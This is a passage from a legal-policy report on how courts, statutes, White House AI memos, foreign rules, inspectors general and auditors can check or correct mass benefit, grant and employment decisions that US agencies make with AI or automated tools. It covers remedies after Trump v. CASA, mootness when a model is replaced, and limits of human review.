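| Social Security administrative law judge | Her own file, and subpoenas if reasonably necessary | None beyond her case, though a court may later hear a class action |
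| Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims | The record the agency used | It can hear class actions |
| MSPB | Discovery, and usually a hearing | It can hear appeals by a group |
| OPM (layoff notices since 2 September 2026) | The agency's record, without discovery | OPM may audit or investigate the agency's action if the record is insufficient |

An administrative law judge decides the claim again from the medical evidence, so she often has no reason to look at the model. That protects the claimant who appeals. But if software wrongly ends 5,000 people's benefits and 1,000 of them appeal successfully, judges can correct those 1,000 mistakes without anyone establishing that they had the same cause.

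A court reviewing the case at the end of the process may not be able to make up for missing evidence. In *Elgin*, the Supreme Court relied on the Federal Circuit to decide constitutional questions that the board could not, but an appeals court works from the record it receives. If nobody obtained the model's error rate or instructions at the start, the judges have little evidence to examine.

An employee's chance of successfully challenging a layoff depends largely on what the software did. She can use the retention register to show that a wrong service date put her below a colleague. She will find it much harder to contest an AI tool's recommendation to abolish her whole unit, because agencies have wide discretion over which positions to eliminate, and layoff appeals mostly concern how agencies rank the affected employees. OPM built the layoff tool that agencies can use to produce those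 rankings, so under the new process it will decide whether to investigate faults in its own software.

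## What a court can order and for whom

People who get a judge to review an automated cut to their benefits still have to ask for the right order. Suppose a federal agency uses a software-generated list to end 10,000 people's monthly payments, and 3,000 of the cuts are mistakes. A court might restore one plaintiff's payments and do nothing for the other 2,999 people wrongly cut off, or it might stop the agency from using the list.

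### The available orders

| Order | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stay pending review | Postpones the agency's action, or preserves people's rights, while the case continues | It ends with the case |
| Setting aside (vacatur) | Removes the legal force of a rule or decision | Removing a rule may not undo earlier decisions made under it |
| Injunction | Orders officials to do something or stop doing it, on pain of contempt | It usually protects only the parties |
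| Declaration | States what the law requires | It does not order anyone to act |
| Back payment | Makes the agency pay benefits it already owed | It does not cover the consequences of going without them |
| Damages | Compensates for those consequences | The APA does not allow it |

The 10,000 people need several of these orders. They first need a stay, which a judge decides on much the same grounds as a preliminary injunction, including whether they will probably win and whether waiting would cause irreparable harm. If they win, they need the court to set aside the screening rule and order the agency to reopen the cuts it has already made and pay what it owes. The trial judge in *Bowen v. City of New York*, the case about Social Security's hidden policy on mental illness, ordered the agency to reopen past decisions. Someone whose landlord evicted her in the meantime would need damages, which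 the Michigan unemployment claimants obtained only by suing under their state's constitution.

A judge can also find a rule unlawful and leave it in force while the agency repairs it. Under *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), the D.C. Circuit weighs how serious the defect is against the disruption that setting the rule aside would cause. Arkansas said it had no other way to assess applicants to its home-care program, and an agency in that position would have a good argument for keeping its formula temporarily.

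### *Trump v. CASA*

Before 2025, district judges sometimes issued universal injunctions, which forbid the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who have not sued. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that these injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave federal courts in 1789. A judge may give "complete relief to each plaintiff with standing to sue", but no more. The case concerned a presidential order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States, but the Court did not then decide whether the order was lawful.

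An order that gives the plaintiff complete relief sometimes helps other people too. If one neighbour sues and a court orders a man to turn down his music, the rest of the street gets a quieter home as well. An order about benefit cuts is easier to limit to the plaintiff, because an agency can restore one woman's payments and keep cutting everyone else's. A plaintiff who cannot get through to an understaffed call centre has a better argument for a broad order, because the agency would struggle to improve its phone service for her alone.

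Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in dissent that the ruling would most harm "the poor, the uneducated, and the unpopular", who are least likely to sue. Many people who depend on benefits fit that description.

CASA has had a smaller effect so far than either side expected. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) identified 34 cases in which judges had issued universal injunctions against the second Trump administration before the ruling. A year later, 14 of the injunctions were still in force. Courts had vacated five, but only one of those decisions relied even partly on CASA. Judges issued universal injunctions in 16 more cases during that year, nearly always after considering whether the plaintiffs needed one for complete relief. One of the surviving orders protects foreign students nationwide from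 the kind of record changes that followed the government's 2025 database search.

### Ways to protect people who have not sued

CASA left several other routes to broad relief, as Sohoni (2026) points out, including class actions, suits by associations and states, and the APA.

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so an injunction can cover the whole class. Thirteen days after CASA, a New Hampshire judge provisionally certified a class of all the infants affected by the citizenship order. The Supreme Court struck the order down in that case in June 2026.

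Class members must share a legal or factual question that the court can answer for all of them at once. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million female employees because local managers had made the pay and promotion decisions at their own discretion. Decisions made with a fixed formula suit a class action much better than decisions officials make by separately querying a chatbot, because the court can examine the formula once for the whole class.

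Courts can allow class actions even where Congress has set up an appeals system. In *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed one for Social Security recipients from whom the agency was recovering overpayments, provided that each member met the statute's conditions for suing.

Some judges are wary of using class actions to replace universal injunctions. In CASA, Justice Samuel Alito cautioned against certifying nationwide classes without strictly applying the rules for class certification. In 2026 the Eighth Circuit suspended an order protecting people who observed or protested against immigration operations in Minnesota, partly because the judge had not yet certified the class. The appeals court called the order "just a universal injunction by another name".

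An association can obtain an injunction for its members without certifying a class. This works well for members of a large union or professional body, but many people on benefits don't belong to one.

The APA may offer the broadest protection, because a rule that a court has set aside traditionally has no force against anyone. In *City of Columbus v. Kennedy* (2025), a federal judge in Maryland held that CASA's limit does not apply to APA cases. In June 2026, a judge set aside most of one set of federal rules on health insurance marketplaces (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Judge vacates most of controversial 2025 ACA enrollment, eligibility rule*), although Congress had by then written many of the same provisions into law. The next month, a judge stayed parts of a second set (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Judge stays Trump administration policies set to shrink ACA marketplaces*).

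This route is at risk because the justices disagree about what "set aside" means. When the Biden administration argued in 2022 that the words do not authorise vacatur, Chief Justice John Roberts called the position "fairly radical", according to JD Supra's *Universal Vacatur in Transition*. Justice Neil Gorsuch was more receptive. He thought it odd for Congress to put a sweeping remedy in section 706 when another section deals with remedies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act*.

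Ilan Wurman, a law professor, supports the narrower reading by tracing the phrase "set aside" to two 1938 statutes, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wurman on “Set Aside”* (2026). One limited the effect of a ruling against a regulation to the person who had challenged it, and Congress changed the wording of the other to avoid giving individual judges a universal power. But the APA does not contain the first statute's limit, which suggests that Congress chose to leave it out. The narrower reading could also leave some injured people without a useful remedy. For example, a patient whose clinic has lost its grant would not be helped by a ruling that only stops the agency from applying its screening rule to her.

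In August 2026 the full Fifth Circuit upheld universal vacatur of two provisions of a medical billing rule and reversed it for a third, according to Mealey's *En Banc 5th Circuit Nixes Part Of Agencies’ No Surprises Act Rule* (2026). On 14 October the government asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the APA permits universal vacatur. Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026), a case-tracking page, estimates a 76% chance that the Court will hear the case. If the Court sides with the government, people facing an automated mass cut will depend much more on class actions.

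### How many errors individual appeals correct

Individual appeals can leave most wrong decisions in place, which weakens an agency's argument that nobody needs an order against the whole system because anyone with a wrong result can appeal. If 5% of the 3,000 people with wrong cuts appeal, and 80% of them win, the 150 appeals would correct 120 cuts. The other 2,880, or 96%, would stand.

The result depends mostly on how many people appeal:

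| Share of the 3,000 who appeal | Appeals | Errors corrected if 80% win | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 24 | 2,976 |
| 5% | 150 | 120 | 2,880 |
| 30% | 900 | 720 | 2,280 |
| 100% | 3,000 | 2,400 | 600 |

Fairer hearings would help very little when few people appeal. If 5% of the people affected by 3,000 errors appealed and all of them won, 2,850 errors would remain. If 80% of appeals succeeded, 62.5% of the people affected would have to appeal to correct half the errors. The patients suing UnitedHealth over its nH Predict tool allege that only about 0.2% appealed.

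The appeals could also mislead the agency, which would see 120 reversals in 10,000 cuts and might conclude that its list was 98.8% accurate when the true figure was 70%. Legal scholar Jerry Mashaw made a similar point about Social Security disability decisions, according to *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026). He argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors, so the agency must monitor accuracy itself.

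Reopening every case would probably correct more errors per hour of staff time than hearing individual appeals. Suppose a file review takes an hour and catches 90% of the errors, while an appeal takes ten hours. Reviewing all 10,000 files would correct 2,700 errors at about 3.7 hours each, while the 150 appeals would correct 120 at 12.5 hours each. But the reviews would take 10,000 hours in total, compared with 1,500 for the appeals, which would be a burden for an office with a backlog.

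If the mistakes have a common cause, a court may not need to order so many reviews. In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), a class action over food benefits in Michigan, the state had automatically disqualified people whose names matched a list of felony warrants. Federal law did not allow disqualification on a match alone. Daw and colleagues note that the remedy was simple because the state could remove the match. Individual appeals are more useful when the errors have nothing in common, such as a misread doctor's letter in one file and a wrong address in another.

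A court may find an appeal process adequate even if 95% of people never use it, because judges tend to ask whether each plaintiff has an adequate remedy, not how many errors the remedies correct overall. In *Garcia v. Vilsack* (2009), farmers accused the Agriculture Department of discrimination in lending and of failing to investigate their complaints. The D.C. Circuit would not let them challenge the failure to investigate under the APA, because each could sue over the discrimination under a lending statute, even though separate suits might do less to fix the system.

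One person's win also does little for others affected by the same policy. Under *United States v. Mendoza* (1984), the government can generally relitigate an issue it lost against someone else. It can also decline to appeal its losses, which keeps the question away from higher courts while it continues applying the policy to everyone who hasn't sued.

In recent immigration detention cases, courts have granted relief one case at a time. By late November 2025, at least 225 judges had ruled in more than 700 cases that a new detention policy was probably unlawful, according to a Politico count cited in Just Security's *Litigation Tracker*. A Florida judge complained in 2026 that some people remained unlawfully detained because of which judge was assigned to their case. Few people would go to federal court over $200 a month, even though many sue to get out of detention.

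### When the agency withdraws its policy

A federal court can decide a case only while its ruling could still affect the parties. Once a ruling could no longer affect them, the case is moot. An agency can sometimes make a case moot by withdrawing the challenged policy.

On 27 January 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memo telling federal agencies to pause grants and loans. Nonprofits sued the next day, and at about the same time OMB issued guidance saying that the pause covered only programs implicated by certain executive orders. OMB withdrew the memo a day later, but the White House press secretary wrote, "This is NOT a rescission of the federal funding freeze." The trial judge blocked the memo anyway, partly because some recipients were still not getting their money.

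In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit vacated that injunction because the case was probably moot. Srinivasan (2026), in *National Council of Nonprofits v. Office of Management and Budget*, applied the Supreme Court's test from *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). A defendant who stops a practice after being sued must show that the practice "cannot reasonably be expected to recur", so that it can't win dismissal and then start again. Srinivasan thought the government had probably met this test because it had disowned an across-the-board freeze in guidance issued before it knew about the lawsuit.

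That reasoning depends heavily on timing. The nonprofits apparently filed shortly after noon and had a copy of the guidance by about 1:30 p.m. An agency that abandons a screening tool weeks after someone sues could not make the same argument. The ruling did not formally end the lawsuit, and the D.C. Circuit delayed its effect to allow time for a rehearing request.

The First Circuit had upheld an injunction against the same memo. Srinivasan explained that the states in that case had also challenged freezes by individual agencies, whereas the nonprofits had sued only over OMB's memo. People challenging automated cuts should therefore challenge the cuts as well as the instruction that led to them, because withdrawing the instruction does not restore anyone's payments.

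### What delay costs

Delay can make a victory much less useful even if the case never becomes moot. The humanities grant holders waited thirteen months after the cancellations for a judgment, although a preliminary injunction protected some of them in less than four months.

In *City of Houston v. HUD* (1994), the D.C. Circuit held that a court could not restore part of a city's grant after the funds had become unavailable. Funds can become unavailable when an appropriation expires, the agency gives the money to someone else, or Congress takes it back. Grant holders therefore need to ask early for an order that keeps the money available.

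A party that wins an appeal may still have to wait for relief. The full D.C. Circuit upheld the injunction protecting the $20 billion climate grants, but then put its ruling on hold so that the government could go to the Supreme Court, according to Mealey's *En Banc D.C. Circuit Stays Mandate Of Split Ruling* (2026).

### When the agency replaces its model

Software can change several times during a thirteen-month lawsuit. Suppose a woman sues in March because a model ended her disability payments, and the agency replaces the model with a new version in June. The agency will argue that her case is moot because it no longer uses the old version.

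After the agency replaces its model, she can still claim the payments she missed, because the agency owes them if the cut was unlawful. Whether the court can still order changes to the system depends on what she challenged. In *Northeastern Florida Chapter v. Jacksonville* (1993), a city replaced its program of reserving contracts for minority-owned firms while contractors were suing over it. The Supreme Court let the case continue because the new program disadvantaged the contractors in the same fundamental way. A new model therefore makes no difference if she objects that nobody reads the files before cutting payments, but if she objects that the old model counted one source of income twice and the new one doesn't, that part of her case is probably over.

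The test from *Fikre* is awkward to apply here because an agency can easily prove that it will never again use a model that its vendor has retired. That should not be enough if the replacement has the same fault, but the woman may need new documents and another expert to prove that it does. By the time she has them, the agency may have moved to a third version.

The agency could also restore her payments and argue that she has nothing left to sue over. If the court has already certified a class, *Sosna v. Iowa* (1975) allows the case to continue for the other members after the named plaintiff's claim becomes moot. The risk is greatest before certification, so her lawyers should request certification early.

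The wording of an injunction matters for the same reason. An agency can easily comply with an order against "version 2" of a model by installing version 3. In the funding-freeze case, the trial judge barred OMB from reviving its directives "under a different name", and the government appealed partly because it feared this would restrict other funding decisions. Injunctions must describe what they forbid in reasonable detail, so a judge would do better to name the practice. For example, an order could bar the agency from ending anyone's payments based on a model's flag until an official has read the file.

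## Rules that bind an agency before it acts on an AI output

A judge who finds a mass benefit cut unlawful might order officials to read each file before acting on a model's flag. Some rules already require such checks before anyone loses money. These rules could help with four problems that lawsuits handle badly: agencies use software without telling people, give no reasons for their decisions, screen cases in ways that courts will not review, and leave most errors uncorrected because few people appeal. How much a rule helps depends largely on who can enforce it.

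### Checking a data match before cutting benefits

The strictest American rule dates from 1988, when Congress added protections to the Privacy Act for people whose records agencies compare by computer. Under the U.S. Code (5 U.S.C. 552a), a "matching program" includes a computerised comparison of two sets of federal records, or of federal records with someone else's, to check whether people qualify for a federal benefit or must repay one. Before an agency reduces, suspends, ends or finally denies a person's payments because of a match, it must take three steps:

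1. It independently verifies the information.
2. It sends the person a notice that states its findings and explains that she can contest them.
3. It waits until the program's own deadline for a response has passed, or 30 days if the program has no deadline.

Independent verification means investigating the particular facts behind a cut in benefits. If a match suggests that a woman has too much in savings to qualify, the agency must confirm the amount, whether she could actually use the money, and when she had it. The match alone might not reveal, for example, that the money belonged to her elderly mother. Checking the timing would also have exposed a common error in Michigan's unemployment system, which inferred fraud in particular weeks from quarterly earnings. The federal rule probably did not cover Michigan's checks, because the state appears to have used its own records.

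An agency's Data Integrity Board, a panel of its senior officials, can waive the verification step if the match shows only a person's identity and the amount another program pays them, and the board is highly confident in the data. An agency can also skip the steps if waiting might threaten public health or safety.

Many comparisons fall outside the definition. An agency does not need to follow the steps when it compares only its own records about benefit recipients, and neither does HHS when it looks for fraud, waste or abuse. A model that scores people from a single database may not be comparing records. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it does not cover charities that receive grants and would not have helped the foreign students whose names officials ran through an FBI index.

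Federal employees get some protection, because comparisons of personnel or payroll records can also count as matching programs. An agency that combined two personnel databases to choose people for dismissal would arguably have to verify the data and hear objections first.

The exclusion for an agency's own records could become more important because in March 2025 the president ordered agencies to consolidate their data. An agency that has absorbed another's records could claim to be comparing only its own. Venzke (2025), in *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance*, warned on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union that the consolidation had implications under several federal laws.

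Two agencies that match records must normally sign an agreement that lasts no more than 18 months, estimates the savings, and describes any assessments of the records' accuracy. The public can ask for a copy. The main change in 2025 was that Treasury waived the agreement requirement until 10 September 2029 for eligible matches through Do Not Pay, its service for checking payees against government databases (Bureau of the Fiscal Service, *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay*, 2025).

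*Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (Vought, 2025), issued by Vought as director of OMB, sets the conditions for the waiver. Agencies must sign a simpler data-sharing agreement that need not include the savings estimate or the accuracy assessments, so the waiver removes a document that might have revealed an unreliable database. Agencies must still protect individuals by publishing a notice of the match, verifying the results and letting people contest them.

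If an agency skips these steps, the affected person can sue it for damages in district court within two years, under the same strict conditions that apply to the dismissed HHS employees. The act does not provide for an order restoring her benefits, so she would have to raise the violation in her benefits appeal or in an APA claim, if she can bring one. Even so, no other American rule does as much to prevent mass errors, because the agency must check the case of every person whose benefits it plans to cut, including those who would never appeal.

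### The White House rules on high-impact AI

OMB set broader rules for AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo known as M-25-21. It requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. The memo presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency uses it in this way to decide who keeps a benefit, detect benefit fraud, or decide which federal employees to hire or dismiss. The list does not mention research or charity grants, though the general definition seems broad enough to include them.

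Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects real use. If a vendor won't share the model, the agency can test the model by sending it questions and checking the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the quality of the data, the expected benefits, the costs and the effects on people's rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI reviews the assessment, and an official signs it to accept the risk.

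Once the AI is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide human oversight. People affected by the AI's decisions must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these safeguards in place or stop using the AI.

Testing of this kind on a few dozen project descriptions from the humanities grants would probably have shown that ChatGPT was connecting almost anything with diversity programs.

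Agencies can avoid the safeguards in several ways. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a safeguard after finding in writing that it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The rules do not cover software that only follows instructions written by people, so they exclude OPM's layoff tool and would exclude many benefit formulas.

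An agency can most easily avoid the rules for high-impact AI by deciding that the AI is not a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026 OPM advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) quotes OPM's reasoning that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the official's review supplies the justification. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, replied that an AI recommendation about a candidate will plainly influence who gets the job. OPM's advice concerned hiring, but an agency could make the same argument about a list of employees to dismiss.

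### What agencies had done by April 2026

Reporters asked 28 agencies whether they had met the AI risk management deadline. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

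The Energy Department reclassified two uses as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified one. Five departments, including HHS, Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor posted an updated inventory. Waivers were very rare, perhaps because an agency does not need one for a use it has reclassified.

HHS rated only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* One is a planned tool for checking the identity of adults who want to sponsor unaccompanied children, FedScoop reported, so at most one of the department's two Palantir screening tools can have that rating.

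The deadline seems to have made some agencies stop or improve risky uses, but people outside government cannot enforce it. In a footnote, Vought wrote that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public". OMB can demand records from an agency, and the agency's own AI officer can order changes. A person who has lost her benefits can cite the lack of testing as evidence that the agency acted arbitrarily, but she cannot sue merely because the impact assessment is missing. The memo mainly guards against mass error, and it provides only weak protection when agencies use screening tools.

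### The public inventory

The duty to list AI uses has a firmer legal basis. *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry's memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, traces it to the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. Under M-25-21, agencies must update their inventories at least once a year and post them publicly.

Because a statute requires the inventory, an outside group with standing could ask a court to order an agency to produce a missing one. The inventory might not be very informative, because entries are usually a sentence long, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*. Brookings found that some offices were unsure what to report and some agencies gave their entries no identifier that would let researchers follow them from year to year.

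People also cannot learn from the inventory whether a tool affected their own case. The inventory reduces hidden use mainly for tools that an agency has formally adopted, and it is least useful when an official asks a chatbot about a file on his own initiative. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that the National Archives exempts AI used for "personal convenience" from the usual retention rules, so such a conversation might leave neither an inventory entry nor a record.

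### New York, Canada and the European Union

Other governments have gone further on paper, though some of their rules are weaker or later than they first appear.

| Rule | Dates | Main requirement | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2024 act on automated decisions | Signed December 2024, narrowed in early 2025 | An inventory of state AI systems, and disclosure of software used in employment decisions | Mainly state officials |
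| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Compliance required since April 2020; older systems had until 24 June 2026 to meet the latest changes | A published impact assessment, testing, notice and an explanation | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation | 25 May 2018 | No significant decision based solely on automated processing, with exceptions | The person affected, regulators and courts |
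| Article 86 of the EU's AI Act | Originally 2 August 2026, but probably 2 December 2027 in practice | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected, who can also complain to a regulator |

New York's act, as first passed, was much closer to what people facing benefit cuts need. It barred state agencies from using automated systems to decide on public assistance without meaningful human review. Agencies had to assess each system every two years and stop using any that produced biased results. The 2025 amendments removed most of this. The remaining provisions help reveal hidden use of automated systems, but they do not require anyone to check a benefit cut.

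Canada's directive covers federal software that assists an official as well as software that decides alone. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and publishes the result. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. The department must also tell people in advance that it uses automation and explain the decision afterwards. The directive deals with hidden use and missing reasons better than M-25-21, because a department cannot avoid it by calling its software advisory. But the directive is an internal policy, so someone who loses a benefit would still have to persuade a court that the decision itself was unfair or unreasonable.

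Article 22 of the GDPR gives individuals an enforceable right, including through a claim for compensation. Governments can pass laws that permit fully automated decisions, but those laws must include suitable safeguards. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to refuse a loan. A fraud score that a benefits office follows almost automatically might therefore be open to challenge. American courts would normally treat such a score as an intermediate step that can't be challenged on its own, so the SCHUFA approach would make much of the screening they can't now review open to review.

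Article 86 will help people who receive a decision without reasons. It applies to AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, and to AI used in dismissals. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay the rules for these high-risk systems until December 2027. The delay does not explicitly cover Article 86, but the article depends on the postponed rules that define a high-risk system, so people probably cannot use it before then.

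Article 22 protects only human beings, so a charity could not use it to challenge the screening of its grant. It also stops applying once an official genuinely makes the decision, so whether it applies depends heavily on what that official does.

### Whether human review catches mistakes

Some studies have found that officials correct bad software output, but in other settings they almost never disagree with it. From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases. At that rate, American officials reviewing 10,000 proposed benefit cuts would stop 58. If 3,000 of the cuts were mistakes, at least 2,942 of those mistakes would go ahead.

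A low rate of disagreement does not prove that reviewers are careless, because the software may usually be right. A child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania provided a better test when a technical fault made its software display wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice a score that did not fit that information.

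Officials may also defer no more to software than to colleagues. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whichever source it came from. A later group of 1,345 civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after a national scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud, which may have made them unusually careful.

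The reviewer probably needs separate information and enough time to use it. An official who must clear 400 flagged cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department said cuts made it "untenable" to keep a human involved in AI decisions (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An agency that replaces staff with AI may have nobody left to check the AI's output.

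The old matching rules are better designed than most newer ones because they specify what the official has to find out, such as whether a person could actually use the money in an account. An official told only to provide "human oversight" may just look at the score the software produced.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies. He argues that people often cannot do the checking these policies expect, and that the reviewers' presence makes bad tools look acceptable. He wants agencies to show that the oversight works before they adopt a tool. One simple test would be to mix files with known errors into the caseload and count how many the reviewers catch.

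OPM's advice on hiring, by contrast, treats an official's independent review as a reason to skip the safeguards for high-impact AI, including testing. If reviewers vary as much as these studies suggest, agencies should test the reviewers as well as the software.

### Making audits part of judicial review

Ordinary administrative law may already require agencies to disclose more about their AI. Skerry cites an argument that an agency that uses AI to write a rule may have to explain in court how the tool was designed and prompted, and how staff checked its answers. The same reasoning should apply when an agency uses AI to cancel grants. This argument requires no new statute, but it helps only people who have learned that the agency used AI and persuaded a court to hear their case.

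*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes requiring agencies to prepare that evidence in advance. An agency that relies on an AI system would have to keep a "Model and System Dossier" as part of the administrative record. The dossier would cover the system's purpose, the source of its data, its error rates for different groups, its known failures, every change to it, the officials responsible for it, and how often officials depart from its output. A system that decides benefits would need much more documentation than one that sorts mail.

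Caputo would also require an agency to announce and explain any update that materially changes results, reasons or the people affected. For example, an agency would have to announce and explain a retrained model that raised refusals of disability claims from 30% to 40%. If an agency replaced the model during a claimant's lawsuit, she could use the record of changes to check whether the new version had the same fault.

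He argues that such an update amends the agency's rule in substance, so the APA's existing process for amending rules should apply. This would have little effect on most automated cuts, because the APA exempts rules about benefits, grants and contracts from that process. Congress would have to impose the notice requirement separately.

Caputo's third proposal, "deference to audit", sets out how judges would use the dossier. If an agency has tested and monitored its system and an independent auditor has confirmed this, a court would presume that the technical parts of the decision were reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the auditor missed. The court would be more sceptical if the agency had not tested and monitored its system. Caputo thinks this suits judges, who cannot evaluate a model but can tell whether an agency followed a testing procedure.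 The auditors could be units inside agencies, outside government auditors, or a central office for the most important systems.

One objection is that this adds paperwork to a government that already has too much. Caputo replies that one audit can cover many decisions, so the cost of oversight should rise more slowly than the amount of work it covers. He accepts that his proposal fails if this is wrong. His argument is much stronger for benefits than for grants, because a $500,000 audit costs 50 cents per case if the system decides a million claims, but $500 per case if it is used once to screen 1,000 grants.

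A good audit shows only that a system is reliable on average. If a tool cuts payments to 10,000 people and is right in 95% of cases, 500 people still wrongly lose money. Courts should therefore not defer on the facts of an individual case. Caputo limits his presumption to technical matters, but an agency's lawyers would have an incentive to argue that it covers more.

The auditors may also lack independence. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president. An auditor inside the executive branch may hesitate to fail a tool that the White House wants to use.

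Caputo's plan would also be hard to apply to informal use. Justin Fox did not formally adopt a system when he pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT, and he would have been unlikely to prepare a dossier. The lack of a dossier would have given the grant holders a strong argument, but only after they discovered what he had done.

A dossier helps only people whose claims a court can hear, so an employee whose layoff appeal ends at the Office of Personnel Management might not be able to use one in court.

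## Inspectors, auditors, inquiries and changes to the law

Some public bodies can examine an automated cut to a payment without waiting for a lawsuit. An inspector general can ask an official what he typed into a chatbot without needing standing, a final agency action or the right court. But the American bodies cannot order an agency to restore a payment, and the president can dismiss the inspectors closest to the evidence. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best test of what outside scrutiny can achieve, because nearly every kind of reviewing body eventually examined the same faulty calculation.

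### Inspectors general

An inspector general works inside an agency and looks for waste, fraud and abuse. Congress intended these officials to be independent and nonpartisan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). They can read the agency's records, subpoena documents from its contractors and report directly to Congress. Under the statute reproduced in FedLexGraph's *Chapter 4*, the agency's head may not block an audit, investigation or subpoena, except in some departments for matters such as national security.

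These powers are well suited to uncovering hidden uses of AI. The humanities grant holders waited more than seven months for a judge to order a complete record, but an inspector general could have asked for the agency's spreadsheets on the day the letters went out. Trade secrets are also less of an obstacle, because an inspector can read a vendor's confidential documents without publishing them.

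The inspector can then only recommend changes. For example, if the Small Business Administration follows its inspector general's advice on classifying high-impact AI, more of its tools may come under the White House safeguards, but that will not reopen anyone's case.

Inspectors general also have little job security. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. A two-sentence email gave "changing priorities" as the reason. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive explanation for each dismissal. Eight of them sued, including the inspectors general for HHS, Labor and Veterans Affairs.

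Judge Ana Reyes found in September 2025 that the president had violated the law, but she refused to reinstate the fired inspectors general. According to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025), she reasoned that losing 30 days in office was not irreparable harm and that the president could have given proper notice and dismissed them again. She then paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for a ruling on the remaining claims. The inspectors' original complaint asked for back pay.

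The notice rule gives Congress time to object to an inspector general's removal, but it does not prevent the removal. An acting inspector general must also tell Congress within 15 days what the office was working on when the president removed its head (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In 2021 the House passed a bill that would have allowed dismissals only for specified causes, but the Senate did not pass it. Such a limit might now be unconstitutional. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) explains that *Slaughter* left open which lower-ranking officers Congress can still protect from removal. One district judge has since upheld such protections.

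An agency can also obstruct an inspector who is still in office. Public Citizen describes a 2025 letter in which the Education Department's acting inspector general complained that the department was interfering with a review. Trump removed the acting inspector general less than two weeks later. Watchdogs also rely heavily on tips from staff. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI systems will not report wrongdoing by default, and suggest research into systems that would alert Congress automatically.

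### The Government Accountability Office

GAO is more independent because it works for Congress. The president appoints its head, the comptroller general, for a 15-year term, but only Congress can remove them.

GAO's audits could measure an agency's error rate, which individual appeals tend to understate. In the earlier example of 10,000 automated cuts, 3,000 of them wrong, an auditor could check 400 files at random. If 120 contained wrong cuts, the auditor could estimate an error rate of 30%, with a margin of about 4.5 percentage points. This would take 400 hours at an hour per file, and nobody would have to sue. The agency would still have to find and correct the wrong cuts outside the sample.

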